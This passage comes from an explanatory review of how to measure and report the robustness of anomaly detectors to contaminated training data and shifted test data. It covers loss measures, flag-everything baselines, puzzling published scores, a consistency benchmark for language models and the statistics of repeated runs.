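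Even a good correction can remove evidence of defects. Han and colleagues found that between 6% and 20% of the deviation in defective areas lay along the directions that the method removes, compared with less than 0.5% expected for random directions. Normal areas lost more, so the contrast between normal and defective areas still increased, but a defect that resembles ordinary variation could disappear.

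### Corrupting training and test data together

In practice, training data may contain anomalies and later data may also change. *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk, December 2025) tests both at once. It presents Co-TSFA, a way to train models that predict quantities such as road traffic, electricity use or cash withdrawals. These models face a dilemma similar to that of anomaly detectors, because they should ignore a brief meter fault but adjust their forecasts when a crisis changes demand for weeks. Co-TSFA trains them on synthetic examples of both, aiming for their internal representation of the data to change only as much as the correct forecast does.

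The study mainly uses clean training data but also corrupts the training and test data in various combinations. The table shows the mean absolute error on road traffic (lower is better) for Co-TSFA and RobustTSF, an earlier method designed for contaminated training data. The corrupted training data have a constant error in 10% of their points, and the changed test data contain an anomaly that lasts into the forecast period.

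| Training data | Test data | RobustTSF | Co-TSFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.193 | 0.155 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0.198 | 0.168 |
| Clean | Changed | 0.865 | 0.206 |
| Corrupted | Changed | 0.954 | 0.200 |

Nearly all of RobustTSF's increase in error comes from the changed test data, which readers couldn't tell from the last row alone. The comparison gives Co-TSFA an advantage, because the lasting anomalies in the test follow the same formula as those it was trained on. On isolated random spikes, which Co-TSFA had not been trained on, RobustTSF usually did better.

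Some of Co-TSFA's results also look miscopied. Its errors on test data with lasting anomalies are the same to four decimal places whether the training data are clean or contain lasting anomalies, while RobustTSF's errors differ between the two cases. These results are therefore weak evidence that Co-TSFA withstands lasting anomalies in its training data.

The four combinations would be just as useful for anomaly detectors, because contamination can make a detector look more robust to later changes. In the earlier sensor example, a detector trained on clean data flagged readings above 16. If new equipment raises the normal average from 10 to 15, with the same spread, that detector flags about 31% of normal readings. A detector trained on data with 5% contamination had a limit of 80.6, so it would flag almost none of them. A tester who looked only at false alarms would prefer the second detector,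 although it misses more faults.

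## Turning test scores into a verdict on robustness

A robustness claim sets a limit on how much performance a detector may lose. Testers can calculate that loss in several ways, and their choice can reverse the verdict even when the scores are the same.

### Ways to measure a loss

Let A₀ be a detector's score under the original conditions, A₁ its score after the change, and c the score it could get without any skill, such as 0.5 for AUROC.

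| Measure | Formula | What does well on it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A₀ − A₁ | Stable detectors, and weak ones with little to lose |
| Ratio | A₁ / A₀ | The same, and any detector on a test where c is high |
| Worst score | the lowest A₁ over all conditions | Detectors that still work in the hardest condition |
| Loss above chance | (A₀ − A₁) / (A₀ − c) | Detectors that keep most of their advantage over guessing |

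The absolute drop is easy to understand, but equal drops can have very different consequences. A fall in recall from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the number of missed attacks, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 raises it by only a tenth.

In their test with darker and smaller photographs, Efe and Temizel report both the absolute drop in AUROC and the drop as a share of the score above chance. AnomalyCLIP, a detector that uses no normal images of the product, lost only 3.0 points, while PatchCore lost 9.7. But AnomalyCLIP started at 57.3, which is 7.3 points above chance, so it lost 41% of that margin, compared with 38% for PatchCore.

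The worst score depends on what counts as a condition. SALAD's lowest AUROC in any single altered condition was 78.0, the best worst-case score of the four normal-reference detectors. When all the conditions were mixed, it scored 62.3, the lowest of the four. The single-condition score is relevant to a plant that sets a separate threshold for each condition, and the mixed score to a plant that uses one threshold for all of them. Adding conditions can lower a worst score but never raise it, so two worst scores are comparable only if they cover the same conditions.

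Two older measures come from image classification. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the mean corruption error, which divides a model's error on corrupted images by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE = (sum of the model's errors over all severities) / (sum of AlexNet's errors over all severities)

The corruption error is a model's error on corrupted images divided by AlexNet's, calculated for each type of corruption and then averaged. A relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images, and the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose corruption raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 80%, model X's from 20% to 50% and model Y's from 35% to 60%. X has the lower corruption error (50/80, or 63%, against 75% for Y), but Y has the lower relative error (25/40, or 63%, against 75% for X). Anomaly detection also has no agreed reference detector equivalent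 to AlexNet.

Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness in 2020, after noticing that an image classifier's accuracy on shifted data is fairly predictable from its accuracy on the original data. A model's effective robustness is A₁ − β(A₀), where A₁ is its accuracy on the shifted data and β(A₀) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy, A₀, typically reach on the shifted data.

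This works only if such a trend exists and is a sensible standard. Ozbek and colleagues tested 11 detectors on water-treatment data, and the correlation between F1 after clean training and the lowest F1 after contamination is about −0.65. A trend line through these results would slope downwards, so a detector with a high clean score could get credit merely for collapsing less than the others.

### A weak detector that looks robust

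Nkashama and colleagues reported in 2024 that, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, raising training-data contamination from zero to 12% lowered DSEBM's F1 from 32.9% to 31.8% and DUAD's from 57.3% to 43.3%. (The higher starting score of 67.5% that the 2022 paper gave for DUAD appears in the 2024 paper under DUAD-LR.) DSEBM therefore kept 97% of its F1 and DUAD kept 76%. An operator who chose by this ratio would install DSEBM, although DUAD scored higher after contaminated training than DSEBM did after clean training.

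A detector that flags everything is a useful baseline for judging such scores. Its recall is 1 and its precision is q, the share of anomalies in the test set, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q). Neither the 2022 paper nor its 2024 successor gives this baseline, but readers can calculate it from the datasets' published attack shares and the group's description of how it split the datasets.

Attacks make up 16.93% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. If the test set gets half of the normal flows and 60% of the attacks, it contains 0.5 × 83.07 = 41.5 normal flows and 0.6 × 16.93 = 10.2 attacks for every 100 flows in the dataset. The share of attacks in the test set, q, is then 19.7%, and flagging everything gives a baseline F1 of 32.8%. By this calculation, DSEBM's F1 before any contamination was only about 0.1 points above the baseline, so it could barely fall before reaching it.

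With this baseline as c, the loss above chance is informative for DUAD, which lost 57% of its advantage over the baseline. For DSEBM, the formula gives a loss of more than 2,000% because it divides a drop of 1.1 points by an original advantage of almost zero. A tester should therefore check that the original score is clearly above the baseline before calculating the loss.

Ozbek and colleagues similarly left a twelfth detector, SOD, out of their comparison. After clean training, its F1 was only 0.201 and its AUROC indicated that it ranked normal records above attacks, so measuring its degradation would have made no sense.

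### F1 depends on the share of attacks

NSL-KDD has a much higher baseline because nearly half of its records are attacks. The table shows the F1, in percent, from flagging every record as an attack in the three datasets in the 2022 paper. Each assumed test set contains half of the dataset's normal records and a varying share of its attacks.

| Dataset | 80% of attacks in the test | 60% | 40% | 20% |
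|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 44.0 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| NSL-KDD | 74.8 | 69.0 | 59.7 | 42.6 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 39.5 | 32.8 | 24.6 | 14.0 |

According to the 2024 paper, either 80% or 60% of the attacks go into the test set. With either split, DSEBM's F1 of 78.5% and DAGMM's of 77.7% at 12% contamination on NSL-KDD are only 3 to 10 points better than flagging everything. A reader who assumed a baseline of zero would find both scores respectable.

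A high baseline also distorts comparisons between datasets. With 60% of attacks in the test set, DSEBM lost 61% of its advantage over the baseline on NSL-KDD, while the autoencoder (DAE) lost 42% on KDDCUP. Comparing F1 alone makes DSEBM seem to have held up better, because it kept 84% of its F1 and the autoencoder kept 75%.

F1 still depends on the share of attacks after the baseline is subtracted, because precision depends on that share. An operator whose traffic contains very few attacks should use the recall and false-positive rate to recalculate precision for its own share of attacks, or ask for those two rates.

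### Scores that should be impossible

Some published results are below the baseline. At 12% contamination on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, DAGMM has an F1 of 15.9% and NeuTraLAD has 24.8%, while the baseline is 32.8% if the test set contains 60% of the attacks.

This shouldn't happen with the threshold rule the group describes, which picks the threshold with the best F1 on a fifth of the test set. A threshold below every score would flag everything, and the chosen threshold must have at least as high an F1 as that one on the data used to choose it. That fifth contains more than a million flows, so the result should hold almost exactly on the other four fifths.

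One explanation is that the split was different. The pseudo-code in the 2024 paper puts 20% or 40% of the attacks in the test set, the reverse of what the text describes. With 20%, the baseline is 14.0%, and none of the published scores is below it. DSEBM's F1 of 32.9% would then be more than twice the baseline, which would make it a weak but stable detector with some skill.

The threshold search may instead have covered only part of the range. Recall divided by precision gives the number of flagged flows divided by the number of attacks. In the results that Nkashama and colleagues published in 2024, this ratio is about 1.25 for DSEBM at every contamination rate. Such a steady ratio would be expected if the search tried only thresholds that flag roughly the expected number of attacks, though DSEBM's scores may simply have changed very little.

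The water-treatment results contain the same puzzle, and the split can't explain it there. Attacks make up 12.14% of the test records, so flagging every record gives an F1 of 0.217. KNN and ABOD each scored as low as 0.200, and LOF as low as 0.216. Ozbek and colleagues also report that each of these detectors missed more than about 70% of attacks in at least one setting, whereas flagging every record would miss none. A limited threshold search seems the most likely explanation.

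None of this shows that the published scores are wrong. Anyone who wants to reuse them should first check in the code which records went into the test set and which thresholds the search tried. Until then, DUAD's higher F1 is a safer basis for choosing between DUAD and DSEBM than any claim about how much skill DSEBM lost.

### Three rankings of the same detectors

Even where the split is clear, the detectors' ranking depends on the measure. The table ranks the 11 water-treatment detectors by F1 after clean training, by largest loss of F1 and by lowest F1.

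| Rank | Clean F1 | Largest loss (smallest first) | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LSTM-AE (0.881) | Isolation forest (0.000) | PCA (0.768) |
| 2 | LOF (0.876) | HBOS (0.007) | HBOS (0.764) |
| 3 | ABOD (0.874) | PCA (0.045) | One-class SVM (0.746) |
| 4 | Autoencoder (0.867) | One-class SVM (0.068) | Isolation forest (0.733) |
| 5 | KNN (0.848) | MCD (0.126) | MCD (0.600) |
| 6 | One-class SVM (0.814) | CBLOF (0.182) | CBLOF (0.572) |
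| 7 | PCA (0.813) | Autoencoder (0.302) | Autoencoder (0.565) |
| 8 | HBOS (0.771) | LSTM-AE (0.442) | LSTM-AE (0.439) |
| 9 | CBLOF (0.754) | KNN (0.648) | LOF (0.216) |
| 10 | Isolation forest (0.733) | LOF (0.660) | ABOD (0.200) |
| 11 | MCD (0.726) | ABOD (0.674) | KNN (0.200) |

A different method comes first in each ranking. Isolation forest's score did not drop, but its highest score was below the lowest scores of PCA, HBOS and one-class SVM. Choosing isolation forest would be hard to justify on these results, despite its stability.

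The choice between PCA and LOF depends on how likely contamination is. After clean training, LOF's F1 is 0.063 higher than PCA's. With a 1% budget of randomly added attacks, LOF's F1 falls to about 0.40, while PCA's never falls below 0.768. If that contamination has probability p, PCA has the higher expected F1 when p × 0.37 exceeds (1 − p) × 0.063, that is, when p is above about 14%. LOF might therefore be a reasonable choice for an operator who has checked the training data carefully, but probably not for one who has exported years of unlabelled logs.

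Ozbek and colleagues recommend PCA and one-class SVM as the best balance of performance on clean data, robustness and compute. PCA took 1.5 seconds to train, compared with 264 seconds for KNN. They limit this recommendation to the configurations they tested, which seems right because they used one dataset and three random seeds.

### Agreement instead of accuracy

All of these measures are based on how well a detector does its job. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong basis, because accuracy was designed to measure performance and nobody has given a theoretical justification for using it to measure robustness. They want a measure that doesn't improve when the model responds more strongly to a change and doesn't depend on how well the model does the task.

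Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's predictions change. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 flows correctly, and noise then changes 100 of its predictions, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays at 90%, although a tenth of the predictions have changed.

Their alternative, posterior agreement, compares the model's outputs before and after the change. Let pₖ(x) be the probability that the model gives to class k for an item x, and let x′ be the same item after the change. Apart from a normalising constant, the measure is

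PA = max over β of the average of log Σₖ pₖ(x) pₖ(x′)

The sum is the probability that two labels, one drawn from each output, would match. β controls how confident the outputs are. At β = 0 every class gets the same probability, and a larger β moves more of the probability to the most probable class. High confidence raises the agreement on items whose most probable class stays the same but lowers it on items where that class changes, so the best β balances the two effects.

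With two classes, PA in this form runs from −0.69 (the negative logarithm of 2) to 0. If the classifier in the example is equally confident about every flow, the best β makes the probability of a mismatch 10% for each unchanged verdict, and PA is −0.33. Here PA depends only on the share of changed verdicts, so it adds nothing to a count of the changes. It adds information when confidence varies, because a change between two low-confidence verdicts lowers PA less than a change between two high-confidence ones.

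Carvalho and colleagues tested the measure on adversarial attacks and changes of domain. They report that it distinguished models better than accuracy did. It also needs no labels, so it would suit an operator with plenty of recorded traffic but no list of the attacks in it.

However, a detector that confidently passes everything gets a perfect score, so testers can't use PA to choose which detector to install unless they also set a minimum level of performance. PA also penalizes a corrected mistake as much as a new one. A finer distinction between two models is useful only if it predicts something that matters to the user.

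Anomaly detectors raise practical problems too. Most produce a score rather than class probabilities, and the method for converting scores to probabilities would affect the result. PA also requires each item in both conditions, or some way to match similar items, which is easy with simulated darkness but hard with traffic from two different years. For contaminated training data, a tester could compare the outputs of the clean and contaminated detectors on the same flows. This would be a good way to find which verdicts changed, but it should supplement recall rather than replace it.

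### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, takes nearly the opposite approach and gives no credit for being consistently wrong. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

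Each model answers each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the single-try accuracy is c/6. The probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. For a family, the researchers multiply the pass^4 of its four questions, which gives the probability that all 16 answers are right. Suppose a model always answers three questions correctly and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy over the family is 96%, but its pass^4 on the fourth question is 5/15, so its family score is only 33%.

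The table shows five of the 18 models, in percent.

| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families. Someone who wants to automate a task without checking each answer would learn much more from the last column.

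Much of this widening is arithmetic. Another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a pass^4 of 93.8%. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77%. Its actual score is 80.5%. The family score makes small error rates easier to see, but it isn't strong evidence that the models are especially sensitive to rewording. Kelly and colleagues also found that the original questions and the variants were about equally hard.

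The family score also combines consistent and occasional failures. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Retrying could help only with the latter. The score also counts refusals as failures. If refusals and a few technical failures counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

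The percentages don't estimate reliability on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also don't compare models with people on the same measure. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once and wasn't tested on the variants.

A tester of anomaly detectors could borrow the idea, since an operator installs one trained detector, not the average of twenty. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a detector that catches enough bots, and the same is true for each of three other types of attack. If the failures are independent, only 66% of runs produce a detector that is good enough on all four. The average recall for each type could look fine without showing this.

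### Variation between runs

Papers usually summarise repeated runs by a mean and a standard deviation, which can leave out what an operator needs to know. At 5% contamination on KDDCUP, DAGMM's F1 averaged 76.3% with a standard deviation of 20.9 points. A normal distribution with these values would put 13% of runs above 100%, which is impossible, so the scores can't be normally distributed. Perhaps most runs did well and a few scored very low, but we would need the 20 individual scores to tell.

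Nkashama and colleagues recommend comparing detectors using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with Holm's correction. For each pair of detectors, the test ranks the differences between their scores by size and checks whether the positive or the negative differences dominate. Holm's correction reduces the risk of chance findings from testing many pairs. Eight detectors make 28 pairs, so at the usual 5% level the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, the next below 0.05/27, and so on. A critical difference diagram then shows each detector's average rank, with a bar joining detectors whose scores don't differ significantly.

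The test needs more data than many studies have. With n pairs of scores, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. Three random seeds can't give a value below 0.25, and five datasets can't give one below 0.06. A value below 0.0018 requires at least 11 pairs. The 2024 diagram pools all the datasets and contamination levels, but four results from one dataset aren't independent. It also mixes clean and contaminated scores, so a detector can get a good average rank because it performs well on clean data. A test of robustness should compare how much contamination lowers each detector's score.

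The 2024 paper also recommends reporting an effect size with the p-value, because a p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is. A common effect size, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, DSEBM lost 1.1 points of F1 with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so d is 5.5, which researchers would normally call enormous. On NSL-KDD, DAGMM lost 8.3 points, but its results varied so much that d is only about 0.9. For a verdict on robustness, the loss in points is the better effect size, because the tester can compare it directly with the tolerance.

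A statistically insignificant loss doesn't show that a detector is robust. Suppose three runs lose 1, 4 and 10 points of recall. The average loss is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 16. The interval includes zero, so the loss isn't significant, but a loss of 15 points is also compatible with the data. If the tolerance is 5 points, the test was too small to decide whether the detector is robust. The tester can call the detector robust if the whole interval lies below the tolerance, and not robust if it all lies above.

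Each interval should come from paired runs, in which the detectors trained on clean and contaminated data share a data split and starting parameters. Pairing removes variation unrelated to contamination, but the interval still applies only to the dataset used.

The lowest of several noisy averages tends to underestimate the true worst score. If a detector's true F1 is 0.80 in each of 12 conditions and each average has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest of the 12 will be about 0.77 on average. This bias is larger for detectors with more variable results and for tests with more conditions. The tester can avoid it by using half of the runs to identify the worst condition and the other half to estimate the score there.

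### What to report

Other people can check a verdict on robustness if the report of the test states:

- the full claim, including the tolerance and the minimum acceptable performance, and when the testers set them
- the exact version of the dataset, and the number of normal and anomalous items in the training, threshold and test data for each condition
- the rule for choosing the threshold, the data and labels it used, and the range of thresholds the testers tried
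- the original score, the changed score and the flag-everything or chance score for every condition, with recall for each type of anomaly and the false-positive rate
- the number of runs, what varied between them, and the score of each run
- the confidence interval for each loss, and how the testers chose any condition that they call the worst
- the code that split the data and calculated the scores
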